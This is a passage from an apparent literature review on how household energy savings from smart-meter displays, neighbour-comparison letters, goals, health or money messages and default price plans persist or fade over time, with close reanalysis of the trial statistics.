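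The Tilburg survey has a related pattern. Households with an offer were 11 points more likely to have fitted LED lamps since 2022 and 14 points more likely to have put reflective foil behind their radiators. But they were also 12 points less likely to always close the curtains in the evening and 14 points more likely to heat the living room above 19 degrees. Van Soest and Curuk suggest that some of them discovered that comfort cost less than they had feared. If so, accurate information from the display led them to use more energy.

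Habituation is easy to confuse with fading novelty. People stop going to the display when the novelty wears off, whereas people who have habituated may still have it in plain view, and even glance at it, but the number no longer prompts them to do anything. People seem likely to habituate to a living-room screen that shows roughly the same figure every evening. Van Dam and colleagues describe displays drifting into the background, like the many appliances that people own without noticing.

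One of their interviewees reacted differently to his thermostat, which clicked whenever someone changed the setting. If the house felt too warm and he heard the click, he asked who had touched it. The click remained worth hearing because it came only with a change. None of these studies measured habituation directly, though. The Osaka logs recorded button presses but not glances at the screen.

Finally, the device may fail or cause trouble at home. One Dutch household saw unexplained peaks of €180 for gas in a single day and stopped believing any of the numbers. Van Dam and colleagues found that people with faulty devices stopped using them even after they were repaired. For people already losing interest, a flat battery could be the "last straw". So reported faults are hard to interpret, because someone who blames the battery may have been about to stop anyway.

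In most of the homes that kept a display in the first Dutch pilot, one person, usually a man, was the main user, and this affected the rest of the household. One parent, who used to knock on the locked bathroom door to hurry the children out of the shower, was pleased that a new device would make it possible to run downstairs and see what the shower was costing. According to Van Dam and colleagues, Hargreaves warned that monitors could increase family conflict. One woman in the second pilot thought her husband had pulled the plug again and said she was "really giving up".

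### What each explanation predicts

What researchers and energy companies should do depends on the explanation. In the table, "removed" means someone takes the display away while people are still looking at it. "Renewed" means the household gets the same display again after a break, or gets a working replacement. "Changed" means the household gets a display with a different design or different information.

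| Explanation | Removed | Renewed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | Savings that came from the excitement disappear | Little happens, because the household already knows the display | People look a lot again, whatever the change is, and then stop again |
| Lesson learned | Savings last | A few looks, mainly after a change at home such as a new appliance | People look more only if they can find out something they didn't know |
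| Cheap savings used up | One-off savings last, and those that take daily effort may lapse | No further savings | No further savings, unless the change makes another saving cheaper or easier |
| Habituation | Savings that depend on being reminded shrink | People respond again, then less and less, probably faster than before | People respond again if the signal looks or sounds different, even with the same information |
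| Failure or friction | Nothing changes where the device had failed, and arguments stop where it had caused them | People return to a reliable device, if they still trust it | People return to a simpler or less intrusive device |

Novelty and habituation both predict that a new design will bring people back for a while, so a redesign does little to tell the two explanations apart. Showing people the same display after a break is a better test, because the break should revive a habituated response but not a sense of novelty. That test is still imperfect, though, since people may have forgotten some of what once interested them.

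More than one explanation can apply to the same home. A couple might learn how much electricity their freezer uses in the first week, get bored in the fourth, and give up when the battery runs out in the sixth month. Asked three years later why they stopped, they could truthfully give any of these reasons. The explanations call for different remedies. A better battery would not have helped this couple much, but a reminder to check the display again when they bought their next freezer might have.

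Researchers can distinguish households that have learned to save energy from those that still need reminders by taking back the displays after a month, while people are still looking every day. If they wait until most households have stopped looking, savings should stay about the same under all five explanations, so the experiment will reveal very little.

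## Experiments that stop the feedback: what remains when it ends

Lynham, Nitta and colleagues (2014), in *Why does real-time information reduce energy consumption?*, took displays away from some households to see whether the devices had worked by teaching people or by reminding them. They recruited 65 volunteer households in one condominium complex in a large American city and got usable data from 58. Nearly all the flats had the same two-bedroom floor plan.

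For the first month, the researchers recorded everyone's electricity use without giving anyone a display. They then gave displays to two randomly chosen groups, while a third group went without. A month later they took the displays back from one of the two groups and let the other keep them for the final month.

In the first month with a display, households used an estimated 3.5% less electricity, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The savings came in the morning and evening. Whether any saving remained after the researchers removed the displays depends on the statistical model. When they assumed a constant effect over the last month, they found no remaining saving. When they let the effect change from day to day, they found a 17% saving between 6 and 9 in the morning, which shrank by 0.72 percentage points a day. If the count of days begins at removal (the paper is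 unclear about this), the saving was gone after 24 days.

The households that kept their displays did not clearly save more than those that lost them. Lynham and colleagues conclude that displays work mostly by teaching, and suggest that education and appliance labels might be more cost-effective than a device that gives constant reminders.

I'd put more weight on their exit survey, which supports a different conclusion.

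A month after losing their displays, households were still better than the control group at judging how much energy appliances use, and about as good as households that kept theirs. But their savings faded, so knowing what an appliance uses may not be enough to keep people saving.

With about 20 households in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from reminders. Morning savings weakened over time and evening savings grew, whereas in the Google trial the morning savings lasted. Small samples often produce contradictions like this. Participants knew from the start that they could keep a display after the experiment, so those who lost theirs knew they could have one again. In the abstract of the journal version, Lynham, Nitta and colleagues (2016) say only that the experiment "attempts to disentangle" learning from reminding.

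### Stopping the letters after two years

Home energy reports have been tested on a far larger scale. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) studied the three longest-running programmes of Opower, the company behind PG&E's letters. The programmes, one in the upper Midwest and two on the West Coast, began between early 2008 and early 2009 and covered 234,000 households, a little over half of them in control groups.

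The rest received letters every month or every quarter. After about two years, the programmes stopped sending letters to a randomly chosen third of these households (the "dropped" group) and kept sending them to the others (the "continued" group). Meter readings continued for more than two years after that, so the trial measures how the effect fades both after feedback stops and while it continues.

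Only about 2% of the treated households opted out of the trial. Between 20% and 26% moved house over the four to five years, and the results hardly change when Allcott and Rogers exclude the movers.

### Action and backsliding

The Northwest utility's meters recorded electricity use daily, so Allcott and Rogers could see how it changed after each letter. Within a week or two of each of the first four letters, use fell by about 0.2 kilowatt hours a day, roughly what three 60-watt bulbs use in an hour. It then rose again, a pattern they call "action and backsliding".

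Among households with quarterly letters, savings shrank between letters at a rate of 0.71 kilowatt hours a day per year. At that rate, a new saving of 0.2 would last

0.197 ÷ 0.708 = 0.28 years,

or just over three months. The next letter arrived shortly before then. The running total shows the relapse too. Four drops of 0.197 would have added up to 0.79 if people had kept up everything they started, but the actual saving just before the fifth letter was 0.35.

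After the fourth letter the pattern nearly disappeared. The immediate drop in electricity use was 0.033 kilowatt hours for households with monthly letters and 0.038 for those with quarterly ones, less than a fifth of what it had been. Allcott and Rogers think people got used to the letters, as theories of habituation would predict.

That may be right, but a letter can also have a smaller immediate effect because people have relapsed less since the previous one and have less left to cut back. The estimated relapse among households with quarterly letters did fall from 0.71 to 0.02 after the fourth letter, though with a standard error of 0.14, there could still have been a good deal of relapse.

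Another explanation for the early relapses is that people tried the tips, found that the tips saved little money and gave up. Allcott and Rogers think this is unlikely to be common. Households learn what a tip has saved them mainly from their energy bill, which comes with a delay, but the relapse began less than two weeks after the letter.

Todd and colleagues did not find the same pattern among PG&E's 145,000 households. Savings became statistically significant within two weeks of the first letter and did not decline significantly in the gaps of up to eight weeks between letters. The researchers suggest that the customers, the year or other outside factors may explain the difference. PG&E posted its letters to different households on different days, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a letter from that of the season.

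But the two results may not conflict. At the rate Allcott and Rogers estimated for quarterly letters, daily savings would shrink by only about 0.1 kilowatt hours over seven weeks, less than two standard errors of a single day's estimate in the PG&E trial. Todd and colleagues say they lacked the precision to rule out a slow decline.

### What stopping cost

The table shows average electricity savings in kilowatt hours a day, from households that used about 30 a day before the trial.

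| | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped group, second year of letters | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dropped group, after the letters stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Continued group, over the same later period | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Extra saving from continuing | 57% | 49% | 61% |

People who no longer got letters still saved about 2% of their electricity, and people who did saved about 3%. So the letters were still working in the third to fifth years, even though the immediate response to each one had almost vanished. A researcher who looked only at the days after each letter would have concluded that the letters had stopped working, even though ending them would reduce the savings by a third.

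On the West Coast, the continued group's savings were still growing when the trial ended, after four to five years of feedback. In the upper Midwest, the continued group's savings fell slightly after the utility cut the letters to two a year. Displays in earlier trials generally did worse.

### How much is left after three years

Allcott and Rogers summarise the decline in the dropped groups as 10 to 20% a year. If each year removes that share of whatever is left, the proportion remaining after three years is

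(1 − 0.10)³ = 73% at the slower rate, and (1 − 0.20)³ = 51% at the faster one.

Their own model, however, assumes that savings fall by the same amount each year. In the upper Midwest, the fitted saving was 0.84 kilowatt hours a day when the letters stopped and fell by 0.18 a year, which leaves 0.31, or 36%, after three years. The same calculation gives 46% in the Northwest and 54% in the Southwest.

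The trial can't show whether the savings decline in a straight line or at a compound rate, because the readings end between two and three years after the last letter. The difference matters more over longer periods. Allcott and Rogers calculate that the savings would run out after five to ten years with a straight-line decline. Compound decline would still leave 11 to 35% of them after ten years. The rates are also uncertain. In the Southwest the estimated loss was 0.09 a year with a standard error of 0.046, so it could plausibly have been close to zero or twice as large.

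Even the pessimistic figures were good news for utilities, because most had assumed that savings stop when the letters stop. On that assumption, two years of letters would have saved each household $41 to $63. Over the four to five years that Allcott and Rogers observed, the savings were $100 to $149.

They also calculated that a single letter saves electricity at about 4.3 cents per kilowatt hour, while extending the programme to two years costs only 1.0 to 1.7 cents for each extra kilowatt hour saved, partly because savings last longer after repeated letters. They suggest sending letters often until people have made lasting changes, and less often after that. This is sensible, but it relies on a straight-line forecast of how savings from a single letter would fade, and no site randomly assigned some households to a reduced schedule.

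### Habits or equipment

Savings that outlast the letters must come from changes in people's habits or homes. To find out which, Allcott and Rogers looked at rebate programmes, in which utilities pay part of the cost of improvements such as efficient appliances and insulation. In the Southwest, 48 in every 1,000 households with letters took part over two years, compared with 44 in the control group. They estimate that these extra purchases saved 14 watt hours a day, less than 2% of the total saving of 860. In the Northwest the share was even smaller. They concluded that the savings came mainly from habits and from smaller purchases that the rebate records miss.

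Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used house moves to separate the effects of habits from those of equipment. When a customer moved out, the letters to that address stopped, but the utility went on metering the home. Departing residents took their habits with them but left behind any door seals or insulation they had fitted. The data covered 1.8 million homes in 38 randomised Opower trials, and in 139,908 of these homes the original resident moved out after the programme had generated at least four letters. Opower generated letters for the control group without posting them, so the researchers could apply the same rule to both groups.

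Their model treats a home's electricity use as a sum:

electricity use = habits + equipment + everything else,

where "everything else" covers things that the letters can't change, such as the weather. While the original resident lives there, the saving has two parts, one from habits and one from equipment. After the move, only the equipment part remains. So the saving after the move measures the contribution of equipment, and the difference between the two savings measures the contribution of habits.

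This works only if three things are true:

- The letters did not influence who moved out. The data fit this well, because 7.7% of homes entered the sample of movers in both groups, and the two groups had used similar amounts of electricity before the trial.
- The people who moved in had similar habits in both groups. Brandon and colleagues could not check this directly, because their data follow homes and not people. They argue that buyers rarely know how much electricity a home uses, and that laws requiring sellers to disclose it covered only 274 of the homes.
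- The equipment stayed in the home and went on working, and it did not spread to the control homes.

If residents took their efficient light bulbs with them when they moved, the method would understate the contribution of equipment. If different kinds of people moved into the treated homes, the error could go either way. Heavy energy users gain most from an efficient home, so if they were drawn to the treated homes, the method would again understate the contribution of equipment. But environmentally minded buyers might also have preferred those homes, and their lower use would then look like a saving from equipment.

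### Half of the saving stayed behind

Before the move, homes with letters used 2.14% less electricity than the control group (standard error 0.18). After it, they used 1.11% less (standard error 0.29), although the new residents had never received a letter. About half of the saving therefore remained (1.11 ÷ 2.14 = 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 78%). The average home had been in the trial for 16 months before the move, and the researchers observed it for about 13 months afterwards, so this is not evidence that the savings last for decades.

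Differences between types of home support this interpretation. Renters saved about as much as owners while they lived in the home, but no detectable saving remained after they left, as expected of people who can't easily replace a landlord's fittings. Homes with electric heating saved 3.0 percentage points more than others before the move, and 2.4 points of that extra saving remained afterwards. Draught-proofing saves a lot of electricity in these homes but very little in homes heated with gas. Environmentally minded buyers seem unlikely to have produced the same pattern.

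Almost none of the savings remained after the move in homes that had received three or fewer letters. That agrees with Allcott and Rogers' finding that savings become more durable as the letters continue.

### Two per cent or fifty-two

Brandon and colleagues reject the conclusion that technology explains no more than 2% of the effect. They argue that participation in rebate programmes is a poor measure of what people install, because someone who buys a few efficient bulbs or a strip of draught-proofing is unlikely to claim a rebate. They also argue that their estimate is precise enough to rule out 2%, which lies nearly four standard errors below it.

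I think this reply mostly succeeds, but the two papers disagree less than the numbers suggest.

 

Allcott and Rogers measured only purchases made through a rebate programme, and acknowledged that households might also have bought bulbs or small air conditioners without a rebate. Brandon and colleagues measured all the savings that stayed in the building. They describe these as technology, but they also include settings. If a household turns down its water heater and the next resident leaves it there, the saving stays in the home without a purchase.

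These estimates come from different households, so combining them requires some caution. If equipment accounts for 52% of the total savings and does not wear out, and 51 to 73% of the total savings remain three years after the last letter, then at most 44% of the savings from habits remain by then, and possibly none.

Efficient equipment also costs money, and earlier evaluations of the letters left that cost out. Using published estimates of equipment costs, Brandon and colleagues calculate that including them would reduce the letters' net benefits by 14 to 56%. They had no data on what the households in their study spent.

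### When feedback reduces investment

Feedback does not always lead people to improve their homes. McCoy and Lyons (2016), in *Unintended Outcomes of Electricity Smart-metering*, analysed 2,456 Irish households that volunteered for a national smart meter trial and were randomly assigned to groups. The 693 control households paid a flat price. The others paid more at peak times and less at night, and received detailed energy statements with their bills. One group of 558 also had an in-home display.

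Across the trial, these measures cut electricity use by 2.5%, and by 8% at peak times. But the treated households later reported making 15 to 21% fewer home improvements during the year than the control group. The difference came from attic insulation, hot-water tank jackets and double glazing.

McCoy and Lyons also write that treated households were 23 to 28% less likely to make any improvement, but those figures are reductions in the odds, not in probability. Their model implies that about 58% of the control group made at least one improvement, compared with 49 to 51% of the treated groups. Treated households were therefore 11 to 15% less likely to make one, which is still a substantial difference.

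The researchers offer several explanations but can't choose between them. Households that had cut their electricity use may have felt that they had done their share. The statements may have drawn their attention to daily use and away from the building. Or they may have found it cheaper to run the washing machine at night than to insulate the attic. All the treated groups received both new prices and new information, so the trial can't show which was responsible. The improvements are also self-reported, and the survey did not cover their cost.

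An electricity meter would hardly register this loss, because only about 1% of the homes had electric heating. The missing insulation would show up in bills for gas, oil or solid fuel. A programme can meet its electricity target while leaving homes less well insulated than they would otherwise have been, and the savings it does achieve will depend more on daily effort.

The display group's electricity savings shrank during the trial, from 4.0% in the first half of the year to 2.4% in the second, although its members still had their displays. Savings in the groups without displays held steady or grew slightly. McCoy and Lyons give no standard errors for these figures, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance.

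### Do nudges fade in general?

Brandon and colleagues compared their result with studies of similar messages in other fields, mostly messages that compare people with their peers. A year after the messages ended, an average of 65% of the effect remained when they were aimed at saving energy or water, but only 4% when they were aimed at increasing charitable giving, savings, voting or compliance with rules. The researchers attribute the gap to equipment, since a person can install a low-flow shower head once but has to decide to vote at every election. This explanation fits the housing data, but the comparison covers only about a dozen estimates from very different settings, and the researchers had to extrapolate the one-year figure for some of them.

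Brandon and colleagues also cite evidence that nudges have smaller effects when researchers measure them over longer periods. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials published in journals with 126 trials by two American government "nudge units". According to Brandon and colleagues, its evidence shows that each extra day of measurement goes with an effect about 0.7% smaller, with a standard error of 0.4. At that rate, half of an effect would be gone after 100 days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.5% reduction per day to a slight increase.

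The *Supplement to “RCTs to Scale”* (2022) relates the effect to the logarithm of the number of days, so its estimates give the change in effect each time that number doubles. The average effect in the journal trials is 8.7 percentage points, and each doubling is associated with an effect 1.2 points smaller, or 2.5 points smaller after adjusting for other features of the trials. In the nudge units' own trials, the estimated changes are slightly positive, with no sign of shrinkage.

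The journal trials are also less reliable, since DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the two sets of results to selective publication. And a smaller effect over a longer period doesn't necessarily mean that motivation has faded. If a reminder gets people to pay a fine in the first month, and the control group pays in the second, the measured effect will be large after 30 days and almost zero after 60.

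## Trials that added comparisons, goals or new messages

The letters that kept reducing electricity use for years compared each household with its neighbours, while most displays showed a household only its own use. The comparison may be part of the reason the letters' effect lasted longer. Designers have also tried adding goals and different kinds of message to keep people interested.

Adding a comparison, goal or new message to a display can raise savings without making them last longer. Suppose a plain display saves 4% in the first month and 2% a year later, while a display with a neighbour comparison saves 8% and then 4%. The comparison doubles the savings at both points, so it is well worth having, but the savings still halve over the year. If the comparison slowed the decline instead, savings might fall only from 4% to 3%. Telling these cases apart takes three randomly assigned groups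 (one without feedback, one with plain feedback and one with the addition) and enough time for savings to shrink, and very few trials have had both.

### Neighbours, smiley faces and the boomerang

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. A household told that its neighbours use 15 kilowatt hours a day has learned a descriptive norm. If people dislike being far from the average, this could lead heavy users to cut back, but also lead light users to use more.

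Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested both possibilities in San Marcos, California. According to a 2018 retrospective by Schultz and colleagues, the local utility refused to share its customers' data, so the researchers chose 290 homes with meters they could see from the street and read the meters themselves. They hung two messages on each door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's recent daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household was below average or a sad face if it was above. This table gives the results in kilowatt hours a day.

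| Use before the trial | Message | Households | Change in the first week | Change over three weeks after the second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 64 | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 63 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 79 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 81 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

Light users who saw only the comparison increased their use, which the researchers call a boomerang effect. Most households were below the average, because a few heavy users pull it up. In the first week, the increases among light users almost cancelled the cuts among heavy users, so the group that saw only the comparison saved just 0.05 kilowatt hours or so per household. The group that also saw faces saved about 0.6 kilowatt hours, or 4%.

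The experiment's evidence for the boomerang effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Every household received a comparison, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without one. The researchers also sorted households using only two weeks of meter readings, so regression to the mean would have moved some households' energy use back towards the average without any message.

Random assignment does allow a fair test of the faces. In the first week, light users with a happy face increased their use by 0.65 kilowatt hours less than light users without one. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Over the later three weeks the difference was 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.43, which just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The happy face probably helped, but it is harder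 to say whether it prevented a boomerang or simply encouraged people to save.

Heavy users cut their energy use less in the later period than in the first week. However, the later figures leave out 41 households that had moved from above the average to below it or the reverse, and the follow-up ended about four weeks after the first message, which is too short to say much about whether the effect fades.

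Opower built its home energy reports on this experiment, and used both the comparison and the approval. Schultz and colleagues put the average saving from its programmes at 2 to 5%, citing a talk by the company's co-founder as well as published research. They also describe an analysis by Costa and Kahn in which some households increased their electricity use after receiving the reports. These households were politically conservative, had above-average use, and did not donate to environmental groups or pay for renewable energy. They may not have wanted to resemble neighbours who save energy.

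### The same letter in Germany

*Social Norms and Energy Conservation Beyond the US* (Andor, Gerster and colleagues, 2018) tested a close copy of the Opower letter on customers of an electricity company in Kassel. Half of the 11,630 households, chosen at random, received four letters over a year, and the other half received nothing new. The letters cut electricity use by 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.2%), compared with savings of 1.4 to 3.3% in the published Opower evaluations.

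The gap was much wider in absolute terms. The Kassel households used about 2,300 kilowatt hours a year, against roughly 12,000 for an average American household, so a saving of 0.7% was 16 kilowatt hours a year. Allcott's estimate for quarterly letters in the United States was 191 kilowatt hours. Germans use almost no electricity for air conditioning, so they can save little by turning it down.

Savings were larger among heavier users, at 3.1% for the tenth of households that used the most. Andor and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of average use in the whole population. On that definition, each household in the top tenth saved about 70 kilowatt hours, less than 2% of its own use, and the group accounted for nearly half of the letters' total savings. The confidence interval for this group runs from 0.4 to 5.7%, so the letters' effect on heavy users may have been much larger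 or smaller than estimated.

German electricity companies usually read meters once a year, so the first three letters repeated the same comparison, based on the previous annual reading. Households could not see whether they had improved, which probably weakened the letters. The trial also could not measure whether savings faded, because one reading before and one after can't show whether a household saved steadily or only in the first month.

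To estimate the letters' lasting value, Andor and colleagues borrowed a rate of decline from the American trials. They assumed that the effect falls in a straight line by 15% of its original size each year, which makes the total saving over the following years

1 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 3.85

times the saving in the first year. Even with this bonus, the German letters would have had to save at least 1.7% in the first year to be a cost-effective way of reducing carbon emissions. They saved less than half of that.

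The Kassel letters also set each household a goal of using 10% less than the year before and offered discounts on efficient appliances. The researchers expected the goal and the discounts to increase savings slightly. The 0.7% saving is therefore a combined effect, and the neighbour comparison alone may have achieved less.

### A live comparison on a display

In *Using in-home displays to provide smart meter feedback about household electricity consumption*, Schultz, Estrada and colleagues (2015) compared three versions of an in-home display with a control group in San Diego. The first showed current electricity use, the second also showed its cost, and the third showed the household's use next to the live average for similar homes nearby.

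Each display had a red, a yellow and a green light. On the plain and cost displays, the colour depended on whether the household was using much more or less electricity than in the previous three minutes, so boiling a kettle could turn the light red. On the comparison display, it depended on whether the household was using much more or less than similar homes, so the light could change when either the household or its neighbours changed their use.

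In the first week, households with the comparison display used 9% less electricity than the control group, and over the first three months they used 7% less. The plain and cost displays made no detectable difference at either point. People nevertheless reported better experiences with those displays and felt more obliged to save energy, so choosing a display by satisfaction survey would have meant choosing a less effective one.

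De Dominicis, Sokoloski and colleagues followed 390 of these households for two years, which is unusually long for a trial of displays. According to the abstract of *Making the Smart Meter Social Promotes Long-term Energy Conservation* (2019), the comparison brought lasting reductions. The estimated saving was 4.6%, but it is much less certain than the abstract suggests. A test across all four groups found no significant difference, so De Dominicis and colleagues compared the 80 households that had the comparison display with the other 310, which included the control group and the households with plain or cost displays. Their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.08, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 11% to an increase in use of about 2%.

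Savings of 9%, 7% and 4.6% over increasingly long periods don't establish that the effect faded, because the two-year figure uses a different comparison group and its interval includes both the original 9% and zero. The trial is good evidence that adding a comparison makes a display more effective at first. It can't show that a comparison makes savings fade more slowly, because the plain display produced no measurable savings that could fade.

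The researchers also asked people beforehand how strongly they identified with similar households in their neighbourhood. Those who identified strongly saved about 2.1 kilowatt hours a day over the two years, and those who identified weakly saved nothing. This fits what Costa and Kahn found, but the test for whether the effect differed between people was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

### Hard goals, realistic goals and goals filled in by default

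A goal gives people something to compare their energy use with, and falling short of it may feel like a loss. A goal may also give them a reason to keep looking at a display after the novelty has worn off, because their progress changes from day to day.

In *Joint effect of feedback and goal setting on performance* (1978), Becker asked 80 families in similar townhouses to cut their electricity use during several weeks of summer. Half had a hard goal of 20% and half an easy one of 2%. Some families with each goal received feedback three times a week, and the others received none. Another 20 families served as a control group. Only the families with both the hard goal and feedback used significantly less electricity than the control group, about 13 to 15% less. With roughly 20 families in each group, the result is imprecise, and the trial was too short to show whether people would have kept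 up the effort.

Harding and Hsiaw (2014) studied customers of an American utility who joined a savings programme and chose their own goals. People who chose realistic goals saved nearly 11% and went on saving, while those who chose very low or unrealistically high goals saved much less. Because the researchers didn't assign the goals, this doesn't establish that realistic goals make savings last. People who pick realistic goals have probably thought about how their household uses energy, and might have saved more than the others even without a goal. Löschel, Rodemeier and Werthschulte (2023) point out in *Can self-set goals encourage resource conservation* that even the programme's average short-term saving of 8% depends on the assumption that people joined at effectively random times. That assumption would fail if, for example, people joined when they were about to replace an old freezer.

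If people choose goals badly, a designer can fill in a default goal. Loock, Staake and Thiesse (2013) tested this in *Motivating Energy-Efficient Behavior with Green IS*, an experiment with 1,791 customers on a utility's web portal. The defaults influenced the goals people chose and led to savings, but they worked less well when they were too far above or below what people would have chosen themselves. A default can therefore improve on a blank field, but the same number won't suit every household.

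Löschel and colleagues ran the most careful test of self-set goals and found no savings. They worked with the municipal utility in Münster, Germany, to develop a smartphone app that let people read their electricity meter with the phone's camera. The app was the same for everyone in the first month, then asked a random half of the users to set a goal for the next 30 days. It showed them how the goal compared with their earlier use and, at the end of the month, displayed a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then set a new goal. All users received information on how much electricity various appliances use.

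Of the goals people set, 59% were below their electricity use in the first month, 28% were at or above it, and about 14% were zero, presumably because people wanted to get past the screen. The nonzero goals predicted actual use well. But people with goals used an estimated 2.7% more electricity than those without. That difference could easily be chance, though the confidence interval rules out savings of more than 2.2%.

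Engagement fell quickly with or without goals. Although the utility offered a €45 voucher for completing the study, only 52% of users in the control group submitted their readings for the first month. That share fell to 29% in the second month, 24% in the third and 19% in the fourth. The goal prompt made little difference in the second and third months, but in the fourth it reduced the share by 4.2 percentage points, or more than a fifth. Failing to reach a goal did not predict dropping out, so the researchers suspect that users disliked the prompt itself.

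Löschel and colleagues estimate that the average user would have given up €7.41 to avoid the goal prompts. This figure depends on how many more people used the app when they could win money for saving electricity. That increase was 2.9 percentage points and not statistically significant, so the estimate is rough.

Savings from the app may have been hard to find. Fewer than 2% of the households the utility contacted signed up, and those who did used about 190 kilowatt hours in the first month, compared with a German average of 264. The researchers also had electricity figures only for people who kept scanning their meters. But the researchers found no savings even among users with above-average consumption.

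The frequency of feedback may explain part of the difference between these trials. Becker's families got feedback three times a week, the Münster users once a month and the Kassel households not until their next annual reading. But frequent feedback on a goal does not guarantee lasting savings. The display in van Dam and colleagues' Dutch pilot showed progress towards a daily target, but the savings still shrank.

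None of these trials randomly assigned goals and then followed people for more than a few months. They provide some evidence that hard goals with frequent feedback raise savings at first, but almost none that goals slow the later decline.

### A message about money and a message about asthma

The clearest evidence that an addition can affect the fade comes from a Los Angeles housing complex for graduate students and their families. Asensio and Delmas (2016), in *The Dynamics of Behavior Change*, metered 118 volunteer households for six months without giving them feedback. They then ran a 100-day phase in which about 40 randomly chosen households received a message about money, about 40 received one about health, and the rest served as a control group.

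Households in the message groups could see their electricity use by appliance on a web page that updated every 30 seconds. Every Tuesday morning they also received an email that compared their use with that of their most efficient neighbours. For the money group, the email gave the difference in dollars a year. For the health group, it gave the pounds of air pollution that the household had added or avoided, and mentioned childhood asthma and cancer.

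In the first week, the money group saved 15.6% and the health group saved 10.0%. Over the whole period, the health group saved about 10%, or 8% when the researchers used hourly data, while the money group saved 0.2%.

These published figures are running averages, so the number for week 14 covers all 14 weeks. A zero average after an early saving means that the money group must later have used more electricity than the control group. Over the first seven weeks its average saving was 6.8%. If every week counts equally, the average for the last seven weeks is

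2 × 0.2 − 6.8 = −6.4%,

which is an increase in use of about 6%. The same arithmetic for shorter periods gives the table below, with savings as a percentage of the control group's use.

| Weeks of messages | Money message | Health message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| 5 to 7 | −0.3 | 10.7 |
| 8 to 14 | −6.4 | 9.1 |

Asensio and Delmas's table suggests that the money group's savings had disappeared by about the fifth week. They write that the savings were no longer significant after seven weeks, which is true of the running average, but the early weeks had kept that average up. Heating and cooling account for some of the reversal. The money group cut back on both at first, but after about 40 days began to use more than the control group.

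The later increase could still be due to chance, because the standard error of the 14-week average is about four percentage points and estimates for part of the period are probably less precise. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the two messages, which grew from almost nothing in the first month to about 15 points in the last seven weeks.

The money message may have lost its effect because it accurately showed how little people could save. A household in a typical two-bedroom flat could save about $79 a year by matching its efficient neighbours. People may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble, much as some Dutch households seem to have found that heating cost less than they had feared. Asensio and Delmas suggest that people get used to a message about harm to others more slowly, and that thinking about money may weaken the wish to do the right thing.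 The trial was not designed to separate these explanations.

It also had no group with the web page and neighbour comparison but neither message. The savings faded much more slowly with the health message than with the money message, but without such a group the trial can't show whether the health message kept people saving or the money message put them off. In San Diego, adding cost information to a plain display had no measurable effect, which is weak evidence that the health message was responsible for the difference.

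A hundred days is also short. The health group's savings shrank slightly, and Asensio and Delmas did not follow the households after the emails stopped. People could also tire of weekly emails about childhood cancer if they continued for years. The flats came with the same major appliances, and many of the residents were young and well educated, so other households might respond differently.

Households with the health message also opened the web page more often, about 1.3 times a week compared with 0.4 times for those with the money message. Around half of all visits came on Tuesdays, when the email arrived, so the emails seem to have prompted many of them. But households that visited more often did not save more than others with the same message. The health message may have increased both visits and savings without the visits causing the savings.

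Motivation did not always lead to the right action either. Refrigerators used about 8% more electricity in both groups than in the control group. In a focus group after the trial, residents said the dials had confused them, and many had apparently turned their fridges colder while trying to make them warmer.

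## Defaults, prices and automation: savings that need less attention

Comparisons, goals and weekly emails try to keep people interested in their energy use. Another approach is to make savings depend less on that interest. Efficient equipment does this, and about half of the savings from Opower's letters continued in the building after the residents moved out. A utility can also change the default, which is what happens when nobody makes a choice (AI agents have default settings too). It can raise the price for a few hours when savings matter most, or install a device that responds to the price automatically.

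Most trials of these methods measure electricity use in a few hours of the day, not over a whole year. In much of the United States, demand peaks on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are running. Utilities need expensive power stations to meet these peaks, and these stations are idle most of the time. A customer who uses less at the peak therefore saves the utility money, even if their total use stays the same.

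### Enrolled unless they opted out

Sacramento's public electricity company tested two price plans in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Its standard price was about 9 cents per kilowatt hour, rising to 18 cents after the first 700 kilowatt hours in a month. On the daily plan, electricity cost 27 cents between 4 and 7 pm on every working day. On the critical plan, it cost 75 cents in those hours, but only on twelve days each summer, which the company announced at least a day ahead. Both plans were slightly cheaper than the standard price the rest of the time.

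Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) analysed the trial in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*. The company invited some randomly chosen households to join a plan and automatically enrolled others, who could leave. It offered both groups an in-home display. A control group of about 46,000 households stayed on the standard price and heard nothing about the plans.

The company sent the invited households two mailings, hung notices on their doors and ran a two-month phone campaign. About 20% joined. The automatically enrolled households got one mailing and a reminder postcard, and 96 to 98% were on their plan when it began. Sixteen months later, about 90% of those that had not moved house were still on it.

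Automatic enrolment would have achieved little if people had stayed on the plan and ignored the price. On critical days, the households invited to join the critical plan used an average of 0.129 kilowatts less than the control group between 4 and 7 pm, whether or not they joined. The automatically enrolled households used 0.305 kilowatts less, out of about 2.5. Both groups contained the same mix of people, so the difference came from passive customers, who stayed on a plan they would not have chosen. They made up 75.9% of households (96.0 − 20.1), so on average each of them cut

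(0.305 − 0.129) ÷ 0.759 = 0.23 kilowatts,

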